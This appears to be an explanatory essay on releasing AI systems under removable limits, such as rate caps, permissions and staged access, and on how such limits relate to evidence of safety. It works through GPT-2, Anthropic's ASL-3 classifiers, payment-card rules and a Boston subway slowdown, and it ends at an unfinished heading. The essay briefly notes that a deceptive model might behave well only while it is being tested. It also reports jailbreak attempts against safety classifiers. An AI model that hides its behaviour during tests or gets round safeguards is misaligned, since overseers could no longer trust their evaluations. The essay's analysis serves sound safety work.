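# Limiting AI Systems in Place of Verifying Them: Throttles in Staged Deployment

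## What it means to release an AI system with its abilities held back

AI developers regularly release systems that they cannot show to be safe. A common response is to release the system with limits. The developer may cap the number of requests a customer can send, deny the system permission to change files, offer the public a weaker version, or give access only to a short list of approved organisations. The developer then loosens the limits over weeks or months as its confidence grows.

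Developers hold back a system's abilities at release because testing beforehand leaves gaps. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons for these gaps. The tools for assessing risk are immature, and people put a general-purpose model to more uses than any test can cover. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other software, other organisations or determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A model can also become more capable after release, when outsiders find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so even a perfect test on release day would go out of date.

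A *throttle* is a deliberate, removable limit on what a deployed AI system can do, how much, how fast or for whom, such as a cap of fifty prompts an hour. Leaving virology out of a model's training data is not a throttle, because nobody can restore the missing ability by changing a setting.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment on safety commitments by AI companies, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a "red team", perhaps from outside the company, that tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model and certifies the safeguards only if it fails to. A thorough record of failed attempts would support assurance about the model as a public chatbot, but would provide very little about the same model running a power station.

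*Staged deployment* means releasing an AI system in steps, each wider or less restricted than the last. In its report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a typical sequence in which verified commercial customers get access first, then researchers with credentials, then the public.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without human input. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and submits the repair. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment.

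Throttles and assurance are different ways to address the same worry, and writers on safety cases distinguish between them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between a "control argument", that the system could cause serious harm but restrictions will stop it, and an "intrinsic argument", that the system could not cause serious harm however people modified or used it.

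Throttles fall into five broad kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it limits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A cap on prompts per day | How many chances for error or misuse arise in a given period | How bad any one output or action can be |
| Speed | A compulsory wait before each payment | How quickly harm can build up before someone notices | The harm that builds up if nobody is watching |
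| Tools and permissions | Read-only access to a database | Which actions the system can take itself | What people do on its advice, and its mistakes with the tools it keeps |
| Model strength | A smaller model, or one that can take in less text at a time | What the system can work out | The permissions it holds, and the stronger model on the developer's own machines |
| Audience | A list of approved customers | Who can put the system to use | What the system does for customers on the list |

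One setting can belong to two rows. For example, a cap on prompts per hour limits volume and also halts an agent partway through a long task. Most of these limits work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Toh and Jain list what a host can still do after release (monitor, throttle, revoke access, patch, retire) and point out that it can do none of these to a copy that someone has downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues confine their proposals to hosted models for the same reason. A developer that publishes its models for download can still withhold a stronger one.

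### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed limits like these in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He divided the ways of controlling such a machine into motivation selection, which shapes its goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. His methods of capability control were "boxing" (confining the machine to a few approved channels), incentives, tripwires that shut it down, and "stunting". *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) reproduces his definition of stunting as limiting a system's cognitive capabilities or its ability to affect key internal processes. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. In the table's terms, stunting is a throttle on model strength, and boxing is mostly a throttle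 on tools and permissions.

Bostrom doubted that stunting would work well. A developer would have to limit a system enough that it couldn't overcome the handicap, but not so much that it became an ordinary piece of dull software. Restricting its data might also fail, because a machine given only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, might infer a good deal about the rest of the world from them. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that stunting and boxing seem only to stall a dangerous system, which a less careful developer's unconstrained machine may then overtake. It also says this view may be too gloomy, since a controlled system might help people reach a more stable situation.

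*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for limiting what a system may access and act on rather than its intelligence. Luuk writes a system's impact on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the set of actions the system can carry out with its permissions and tools. Each runs from 0 to 1. If I is zero, KC + C remains, because an unintelligent system with relevant knowledge and broad permissions can still do damage. The impact is zero whenever C is zero, but this conclusion is built into the formula, since C multiplies every term.

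Luuk also ran simulations in which agents made discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. For example, if the two agents need 10 and 86 days without approvals, and approvals add about 32 days to each, the totals become 42 and 118 days, a ratio of 2.8. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration, not a model of deployed AI, but they show how a fixed delay can slow the fastest system proportionally more than the others.

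In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the weakest version to the strongest. GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company wanted to study the risks of each size before publishing the next, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, likewise describes the reduced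 release as an attempt to gain time.

OpenAI used the time to give research partners access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, the Middlebury Institute examined use by extremists, and the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting synthetic text. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums where they expected misuse to begin. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, and it had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues caution that these observations reveal little about states and skilled criminal groups, which do not plan on public forums.

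While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, students replicated the model. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University released a similar model. OpenAI's team eventually concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated outsiders could reproduce the results. OpenAI also could not take back any size of the model once it had published it for anyone to download.

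Hosting a model lets its developer reverse a step in deployment, and *Deployment Corrections* is largely about how to use that power. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty restrictions that a developer might impose on a model already in use, under five headings: users, frequency of access, capabilities and features, use cases, and shutdown. The restrictions include blocking individuals, capping the number of prompts, calls, users and applications, limiting the model's tools and autonomy, and cutting the power. Developers can combine them, for example by letting outside auditors retrain the model while denying that feature to everyone else. They can also set a restriction to trigger automatically where a failure would happen too fast for people to meet and decide on a response.

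The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a company has run its model safely for a long time under a cap on prompts per hour, then raises the cap substantially because customers ask for more. Hobbyists had already been building agents on the model, but the agents ran out of prompts a few minutes into each hour. Under the higher cap the agents work, and startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that agents running on the model are helping to destabilise a small country's government, and others are found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the cap for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, and then lifts the cap again. The old cap had been preventing a use that nobody had tested for. O'Brien and colleagues also expect developers to hesitate to restore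 such limits, since customers come to depend on the full service and may leave for a competitor.

Throttled release is now ordinary practice for the strongest models. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged rollouts, sandboxes (sealed environments where a model can't reach sensitive systems), rate limits, human approval before a model runs code, and time limits on autonomous operation. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further at the end of November 2026 and held back general release of its new advanced models while safety measures catch up.

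### The argument for throttling

Developers rarely explain why a limit should make it acceptable to release a system they cannot show to be safe. The reasoning depends on four premises.

1. The limit holds.
2. Harm within the limit is tolerable.
3. The limited period yields evidence or protection.
4. The developer lifts the limit only when that evidence or protection exists.

If all four are true, the developer can release the system now, under the limit, without first having assurance about the unrestricted version.

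The first premise concerns whether the restriction holds, which it may not if the model leaks. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model itself. According to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone needs to run it, leaked twelve days later. The second premise concerns what can still go wrong when the limit works. For example, a limit of fifty prompts an hour constrains a spammer but does little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

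A developer who never meant to lift the limit could stop at the first two premises. The third and fourth concern what comes afterwards. In the third, evidence means learning something about the system that bears on its wider use, such as what OpenAI's partners found about GPT-2. In the fourth, protection means that the world, or the system's safeguards, can cope better by the time the limit is lifted, even if no one has learned more about the system itself. Better detectors of machine-written text would count. The time this takes varies, and Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects needs at least several weeks and sometimes years.

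The fourth premise is about the developer's conduct. In the invented case from *Deployment Corrections*, the company raised its cap because customers wanted it raised. It had a long safe record under the old cap, but no evidence about what people would build under the new one. Karnofsky's primer describes commitments meant to prevent this, under which a company delays deploying a model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. Johnson (2026) reported a looser condition of the same sort in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend the six-week delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

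Supporters of throttled release say that some dangers appear only in real use, so it is better to encounter them first on a small scale, where limits contain the damage even if other safeguards fail. They also value the time that throttled release gives everyone else to prepare, which was much of OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

Sceptics argue that a limit delays a dangerous system without making it safer, and that another developer may release an unrestricted one in the meantime. They also expect developers to loosen limits before there is enough evidence to judge the system because, as Luuk observes, commercial pressure pushes them to grant broad permissions and gradually remove approval steps that slow a product down.

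## What a restriction claims, and why the claim still needs evidence

A developer who releases an AI system under a limit is claiming that the limit works. If a company gives its model read-only access to a hospital's records, for example, it is claiming that the model cannot change a prescription. This may be much easier to check than a claim about the model's judgement, but somebody still has to check it, because the model's account might be read-only in one part of the records system and have editing rights in another.

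### The parts of a safety case

Assurance needs a claim, evidence, an argument and someone able to check all three. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot change a prescription". Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, logs or the list of permissions an administrator has granted. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds its safety cases from these three parts and has government bodies or accredited outsiders check whether the case is complete and the evidence authentic.

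The argument that a restriction works is easy to neglect. Suppose the company asks the model a thousand times to alter a prescription, and no prescription changes. If the account lacks permission to edit, no wording of the request would have worked. If the model could have made the change but declined, a different wording might succeed. A log of the prescriptions would look the same either way, so the company has to inspect the permissions before it can argue that the model is unable to make the change.

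Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers work from a detailed specification. Once a regulator has certified a design, the case changes little until the design does. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update a model while other companies' products are running on it. A safety case for an AI system therefore needs to be kept up to date. Yet of the 112 studies that *A Structured Approach* reviews, at most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. Studies also often argue that a new system is no worse than an old one without establishing whether anyone showed the old one to be safe.

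### Limits by design and limits of the model

A developer that throttles an AI system can argue that the system cannot do serious harm under those limits, instead of having to argue that it behaves safely.

The claim about behaviour covers situations that nobody has tested, whereas the claim about limits depends much more on the software around the model. A database administrator can send every type of editing command from the model's account and check that the database rejects each one, and the result will hold whatever the model is inclined to do.

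However, the developer needs separate evidence that the limits hold and that nothing seriously harmful remains possible within them. The hospital's database tests support only the first claim, since a model that cannot edit a prescription can still tell a nurse the wrong dose.

*A Structured Approach* uses control and intrinsic arguments to support two types of claim. *Control-based* claims rest on the system's design. They include claims that the system cannot send commands to industrial equipment, reach the internet, run tools outside an approved list or handle anything but text. *Intrinsic* claims rest on the model itself, and include claims that it cannot deduce anything beyond an approved body of knowledge or start a task without an instruction.

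Refusals can belong to either type. The claim is intrinsic if the model learned in training to decline requests about explosives, and control-based if a separate filter blocks the answer. A user who sees "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the model or a filter produced the refusal.

To support a control-based claim, a developer inspects the mechanism and reasons about what it prevents. For example, a system with no connection to any outside network cannot send private data out over one. That inference is sound, so most of the work is checking that the system has no such connection, including through its approved tools. It also helps to hire people to attack the limit, because they may find a route the designers forgot.

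Intrinsic claims have no comparable mechanism to inspect. Testers try to elicit the behaviour, and the developer generalises from their failures to do so. Researchers can add evidence from the model's internal workings, but they cannot read its limits there as an administrator reads a list of permissions. *A Structured Approach* classes the main reasoning behind both types of claim as deductive, which makes intrinsic claims look firmer than they are. A developer can deduce that a model will not reveal a secret it does not know. But the developer needs testing to show that the model does not know the secret, and a more skilful tester might still draw it out. Showing that a model cannot work something out would be harder still, as Bostrom's peptide example suggests.

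One weakness of control-based claims is that they need extra premises. The developer must also show that nobody will steal the system's weights or modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities. A thief could run the model on other machines without any of the developer's permission limits or filters, so the evidence for a company's throttles must include evidence about its computer security.

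### What companies publish and what the EU asks for

Companies' published policies contain little of this evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their public policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

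The scores for safeguards against misuse, such as filters and usage monitoring, show that companies describe restrictions better than they support them with evidence. Four companies scored 50% for defining their safeguards, but none scored above 25% for proof that the safeguards were sufficient. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any process for outsiders to verify its safeguards, and both left it optional. No company set a measurable target, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), or promised to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

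Meta's framework sets a limit without the evidence that it would hold. For models at its critical risk level, Meta restricts access to "a small number of experts". Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75% for specifying the security each capability level requires, but 10% for its security measures. A reader learns who should have access but very little about what would keep everyone else out. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures and 50% for proof, the highest proof score of the twelve companies, because it uses formal methods (mathematical checks that software obeys a rule) on some of those measures.

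These are scores for documents, and a company may test its safeguards more thoroughly than its framework suggests. But evidence that a company does not share gives outsiders little assurance.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the European Union's Code of Practice, which lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a developer that first gives registered users access through its own servers, then opens access further after successful monitoring. The summary treats the Code's examples as measures that developers must consider, while *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, describes them as measures that may be appropriate.

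On either reading, staging access does not settle whether a release is safe enough. Under Commitment 5 of the Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories must use mitigations that make a model's "systemic risks" (the large-scale dangers particular to the most capable models) acceptable. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. A developer that admits only registered users has chosen a mitigation, but it still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can check this because, according to BCLP, signatories must send it a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market.

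It is also hard to judge whether monitoring has been "successful". A month without reported incidents might mean that the system is safe with registered users, or that the monitoring missed incidents that occurred.

### When one safeguard can replace another

The payment-card industry has had to decide when an organisation may replace a required safeguard with another. Organisations that store, process or transmit card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which has twelve principal requirements, such as encrypting card data sent over public networks. An organisation that cannot meet a requirement as written may propose a different safeguard, called a "compensating control".

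The standard's Appendix B, as reproduced by WithPCI, sets strict conditions for the substitute. It must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and go beyond what the other requirements already demand. Suppose a shop has an old till that cannot encrypt the card numbers it stores. The shop cannot offer its access logs as a substitute, because the standard already requires them. It might disconnect the till from every other machine, which would stop a thief working remotely. But encryption also protects the numbers if someone steals the till, so the shop would need to protect against that too.

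The organisation also needs a good reason for the substitution. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* limits compensating controls to organisations with a legitimate, documented constraint, often an old system they cannot update. An organisation cannot use a compensating control to excuse a requirement it has already missed. It records the constraint and the substitute on a worksheet, and an assessor examines the result. The Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing any control they helped to design or install.

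Many throttles would fail these conditions. If a developer has not tested whether its model gives out dangerous instructions, a cap on prompts does not provide a similar level of defence, because a single dangerous answer can still get through. Anthropic (2023) borrows the card industry's term in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In plans it added in October 2024, vetting a partner organisation "will act as a compensating control" where the partner's work requires looser safeguards. Much like the card industry's rule, the policy requires Anthropic to demonstrate that the alternative controls for such users give "equivalent levels of assurance".

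#### Slow trains in Boston

In March 2023, Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, slowed its entire subway because it could not show that its track was sound. State safety inspectors visited the Red Line on 6 March and asked for records of the authority's response to defects found in recent track measurements. The next day, according to Streetsblog Mass' *How Red Line Track Defects Prompted Last Week's Systemwide Slowdown* (2023), they demanded daily reports of urgent defects and repairs. The MBTA could not comply. Its interim head, Jeffrey Gonneville, said in Streetsblog Mass' *Systemwide Slow Zone* (2023) that his staff "did not have confidence" in the documentation. On 9 March the authority restricted trains to between 10 and 25 miles per hour.

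The MBTA could no longer support the claim that its track was in good repair, so it claimed instead that trains could run slowly on track that might not be. This claim had some basis. CommonWealth Beacon's *Documentation breakdown blamed in T subway slowdown* explains that the authority already used lower speeds to make accidents less likely on problematic track. It was also easy to check whether trains were obeying the limit. Gonneville acknowledged that there could still be an incident.

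He told CBS News, in *MBTA lifts some speed restrictions on train lines*, that the trains had slowed down until staff could verify that every defect had been dealt with. But narrower limits soon replaced the general one. According to the MBTA's *Speed Restriction Report* (2023), crews and six teams of consulting engineers inspected the track. By 10 March they had verified conditions on the Red, Orange and Blue Lines, and the authority lifted the general limit there. It kept local restrictions on 31.9% of that track until staff could validate or repair each defect. The general limit on the Green Line lasted until 20 March.

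Running trains slowly gave the engineers time, but it did not produce the evidence. A week of uneventful journeys at 15 miles per hour would have shown little about whether the track could bear trains at normal speed.

The MBTA concluded that the records were inadequate because it had no documented process for following up track measurements. It had done little or no follow-up on the tests of August 2022, and many of the same defects appeared again in February. An independent investigation covered by METRO Magazine also found that staff identified defects inconsistently and did not verify them. Under the MBTA's new rules, supervisors, track engineers and their managers must review a repair before anyone lifts a restriction. They then send a recommendation, with supporting data, to three senior officials.

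#### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had a similar gap in its evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It was concerned about models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force gave Anthropic two routes to deployment. It could show that a model's capabilities were far enough below this threshold (an intrinsic claim), or it could put stronger protections in place, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3 (a control-based claim).

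Tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger ASL-3 protections, so it adopted them as a precaution. OpenAI later took a comparable precaution with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic still relied on an intrinsic claim, however, because to use ASL-3 it had to determine that the model was not capable enough to need the next level, ASL-4.

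The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screened prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also began to cap the flow of data out of the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough cap would make copying them slow and give security staff a better chance of noticing a theft. This throttle on the company's own network supports the premise that nobody will steal the model and run it without the classifiers.

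Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the evidence that the protections were sufficient. In a public challenge, people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

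These results show that the method can make misuse much harder, but they are weaker evidence about the product Anthropic released. The company ran the challenge on earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat. The challenge also concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic did test versions close to release, with its own staff and outside partners. Those tests and its reward scheme for finding jailbreaks uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company had remedies.

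Anthropic saw no solid statistics from which to calculate the risk, so it set itself the qualitative standard of putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. Outsiders took part in the testing, but Anthropic itself judged that the protections met the standard. Payment-card rules, by contrast, do not let assessors approve controls they designed.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Showing this convincingly may become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached another threshold, for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A developer that can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability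 has to rely more on the limits placed on it.

### Does verifying the limit bring back the original problem?

Developers use a throttle because they cannot verify the system, so they may seem to gain nothing if they must verify the throttle instead.

A restriction usually reduces what has to be verified. The MBTA could not determine the condition of every rail in an evening, but it could determine how fast its trains were going. Similarly, a permission check is conventional software written to a specification. Engineers can read it, test it against every type of command and sometimes prove that it obeys a rule, as Amazon does with some of its security measures. They cannot do the same for the whole behaviour of a language model. Evidence about the permission check may also remain valid after the model is replaced. If the hospital installs a new version, the database will still reject edits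 from the model's account, although a more capable model might be better at finding a way round.

The gain is smaller when the limit is a trained model. Anthropic cannot inspect a classifier and deduce that it will catch every dangerous request, so it has to test the classifier by attacking it, much as it would test Claude. Testing the classifier is still a narrower task, because the classifier only has to recognise one class of requests. But the tests provide the same kind of uncertain evidence, since new attacks may defeat a classifier that passed every earlier test.

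The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns the harm that remains possible within a limit. That harm depends on what the model can do with the access it keeps, so a developer cannot assess it by examining the limit alone. For example, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore concentrated on making sustained help hard to get, and accepted weaker protection against threats that need only a little guidance. If a later model could give decisive help in a single conversation, the classifiers might no longer be enough, even if they worked as well as before. A developer that limits a model can worry less about how the model is inclined to behave, but still has to measure what it can do within the limit.

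## When a limit prevents harm and when it postpones it

Even if a developer shows that a limit holds and that little goes wrong under it in any given week, the limit may not have made the system's release safer overall. If the system runs long enough, the same accidents may still happen, spread over a longer time.

A throttle is *load-bearing* if removing it would make the expected harm unacceptable and the throttle actually prevents that harm. *Risk deferral* lowers the harm per day without changing the harm expected over the system's whole use. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100.

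A throttle is load-bearing if removing it would raise the total expected harm, from the system's first day of use to its last, from an acceptable level to an unacceptable one. If removing it would only bring the same total harm sooner, the throttle defers risk. Harm per day is a poor guide because almost any cap on volume lowers it. A throttle may also not be load-bearing because the system would be harmless without it. For example, a cap on how many spelling mistakes a program may correct each hour prevents very little harm.

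### The same risk over more days

Take an agent that pays a company's invoices, and suppose that each payment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious error, such as sending the money to the wrong account. Call that chance p. A single payment goes right with probability 1 − p, and if errors are independent of each other, n payments all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one serious error is therefore

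1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1,000 payments a day, the agent makes 30,000 payments in 30 days, and the chance of at least one serious error is about 95%. If the company caps the agent at 50 payments a day, the agent makes 1,500 in the same period, and the chance falls to about 14%. But the capped agent reaches 30,000 payments after 600 days, and by then its chance of at least one serious error is also about 95%.

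| Payments made | Day reached at 1,000 a day | Day reached at 50 a day | Chance of at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 30 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 100 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 600 | 95% |

The expected number of errors, n × p, depends on the number of payments but not on how many days they take. For 30,000 payments, the company would expect three errors whether it made the payments in one month without the cap or over 20 months with it, so the cap only defers the errors.

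The result is different if the cap reduces the total number of payments the agent ever makes. Suppose the company will retire the agent after 600 days with or without a cap, and has enough invoices to keep it busy until then. Without a cap, the agent would make 600,000 payments and about 60 serious errors. With the cap, it would make 30,000 payments and about three serious errors. But someone still has to pay the other 570,000 invoices, and if the company's clerks make serious errors just as often, the cap has prevented no harm. A fair comparison counts the harm from all 600,000 payments, whoever makes them.

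Slowing the agent can even add risk, because some dangers grow with time rather than with the number of actions. For example, if a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of stealing the agent's banking password, spreading the same invoices over 600 days instead of 30 raises the total chance of theft from 0.3% to about 6%.

Real requests also differ in how risky they are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by giving each query its own "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. The formula for the chance of at least one bad answer then becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability slightly above zero, and these small probabilities add up over a large deployment. A model may therefore give only safe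 answers in a small trial but some dangerous ones over billions of requests, even if the requests are of the same type.

The same researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use a small test to predict how risky the riskiest query would be in a much larger deployment. They generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, estimated how likely each query was to elicit a harmful answer, and extrapolated from the trend among the ten riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The riskiest query's probability of eliciting a harmful answer tended to rise with the number of queries. A daily cap slows the growth in queries, but the total keeps rising.

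Jones and colleagues also point out that a few queries often account for much of the risk. Suppose 29,970 of the agent's payments carry no risk, and the other 30, all to new foreign suppliers, each have a 1-in-10 chance of a serious error. The company still expects three errors, and the chance of at least one is about 96%. A daily cap would still postpone these errors, but a rule barring the agent from paying new foreign suppliers would prevent all of the agent's errors, though a clerk would have to handle those 30 payments.

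### Faults that repeat until someone notices

The calculation above treats errors as separate accidents. Many software faults repeat instead. Suppose the agent corrupts its list of bank details, so that every later payment goes to the wrong account until someone stops it. The loss from one such fault is then about

rate × reaction time × loss per action,

where the reaction time runs from the first harmful action to the moment someone or something stops the system.

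If a clerk notices after half a day and each wrong payment costs $200, an agent making 1,000 payments a day loses the company 500 × $200, or $100,000. Capped at 50 payments a day, it loses 25 × $200, or $5,000. If each payment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a fault like this, the company can expect about three faults in 30,000 payments at either speed. They would cost about $300,000 without the cap and $15,000 with it. The cap lowers the total by a factor of 20, and a company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one depends on the cap to stay in business.

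This saving depends on the clerk noticing after a fixed time. Suppose instead that an auditor checks every hundredth payment and nobody else is watching. The fast agent reaches the next check within two and a half hours and the slow agent within two days, but either can make up to 100 wrong payments first. Slowing the agent doesn't reduce this number, because it delays the discovery of mistakes by the same proportion. A company that wants its cap to reduce losses needs checks at fixed times, such as a review every morning.

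The cap also cannot reduce the loss from a fault below one wrong payment. If the clerk reacts within ten minutes, the fast agent makes about seven wrong payments, while the slow agent, which makes a payment only every 29 minutes, makes one. The cap then reduces the loss by a factor of about seven, not 20. If the clerk reacted within a minute, the cap would make no difference.

A single action can also do all the damage. Suppose the serious error is deleting the only copy of the company's accounts, and that it happens after 10,000 actions on average. That takes ten days at full speed and 200 days under the cap. Nobody can reduce the loss by reacting quickly afterwards. The cap lets the company keep its accounts for about 190 more days on average, which is useful, but the chance of losing them within 30,000 actions is still 95%.

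### When the delay ends in a repair

Delay is valuable if the danger shrinks in the meantime. Suppose the company's engineers fix the cause of the agent's errors on day 60, which reduces the chance of a serious error from 1 in 10,000 per payment to 1 in a million. An uncapped agent would have finished all 30,000 payments a month earlier, with a 95% chance of at least one serious error. The capped agent makes only 3,000 payments by day 60 and the other 27,000 after the fix. Its chance of at least one serious error over the whole job is about 28%.

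If the company lifts the cap on day 60 without the repair, the agent finishes the remaining payments in 27 days and its overall chance of a serious error returns to 95%. The company could not have used the agent's record from the first 60 days to distinguish the two cases, because the cap and the payments were the same in both.

Engineers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and a slow agent produces few errors for them to study. At 50 payments a day, the company would wait an average of 200 days for the first error. Its engineers would probably have to find the fault another way, such as by running the agent on invented invoices.

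The world outside can also become safer while a limit is in place, as OpenAI hoped when it released GPT-2 in stages. For example, if banks start letting companies recall a mistaken payment within a week, later errors cost less, so a company that has postponed most of its payments benefits more than one that has already made them.

### What a load-bearing throttle needs

These cases suggest five conditions for a limit to prevent harm. The first is that the harm must depend on the quantity being limited. A cap on payments can reduce losses from wrong payments, but it would not stop the agent from emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

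The limit must also be hard to get around. If each copy of the agent is capped at 50 payments a day, but employees can start another copy whenever one reaches its cap, then 20 copies can make 1,000 payments a day and the cap makes the company no safer. A limit on the company's bank account would be harder to avoid, since all 20 copies have to use that account.

A limit prevents harm only if the harm grows with the quantity being limited. The harm from wrong payments grows roughly in proportion to their number, since 500 of them cost about 20 times as much as 25. The harm from dangerous knowledge doesn't grow this way if one answer is enough to cause it, but it may if a person needs dozens of answers, as Anthropic assumed an amateur weapon-maker would.

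If a throttle slows harm without blocking it, someone must be able to react before the harm becomes unacceptable. Rearranging the loss formula shows how tight the throttle has to be. If the company can tolerate a loss of $10,000 from one fault, wrong payments cost $200 each and a clerk needs half a day to notice, the agent may make at most 50 payments in half a day, or 100 a day. A cap of 50 a day meets this condition and a cap of 200 does not, although both are far below the agent's full speed. If a throttle blocks the harmful action altogether, no one needs to react quickly.

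Finally, the limit must last as long as the danger does. The danger may end because engineers repair the fault, the outside world adapts, or the company retires the system. If the limit ends earlier, it only postpones the remaining harm. This is the condition a developer can most easily break by accident, since a throttle causes daily inconvenience and the danger it holds back may never have been visible.

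A permanent cap can meet this last condition without any repair if it reduces the total amount of dangerous work and nobody else does the same work just as badly. But most developers in a staged deployment plan to lift their caps eventually, so they need the danger to end first.

### Cruise's smaller fleet

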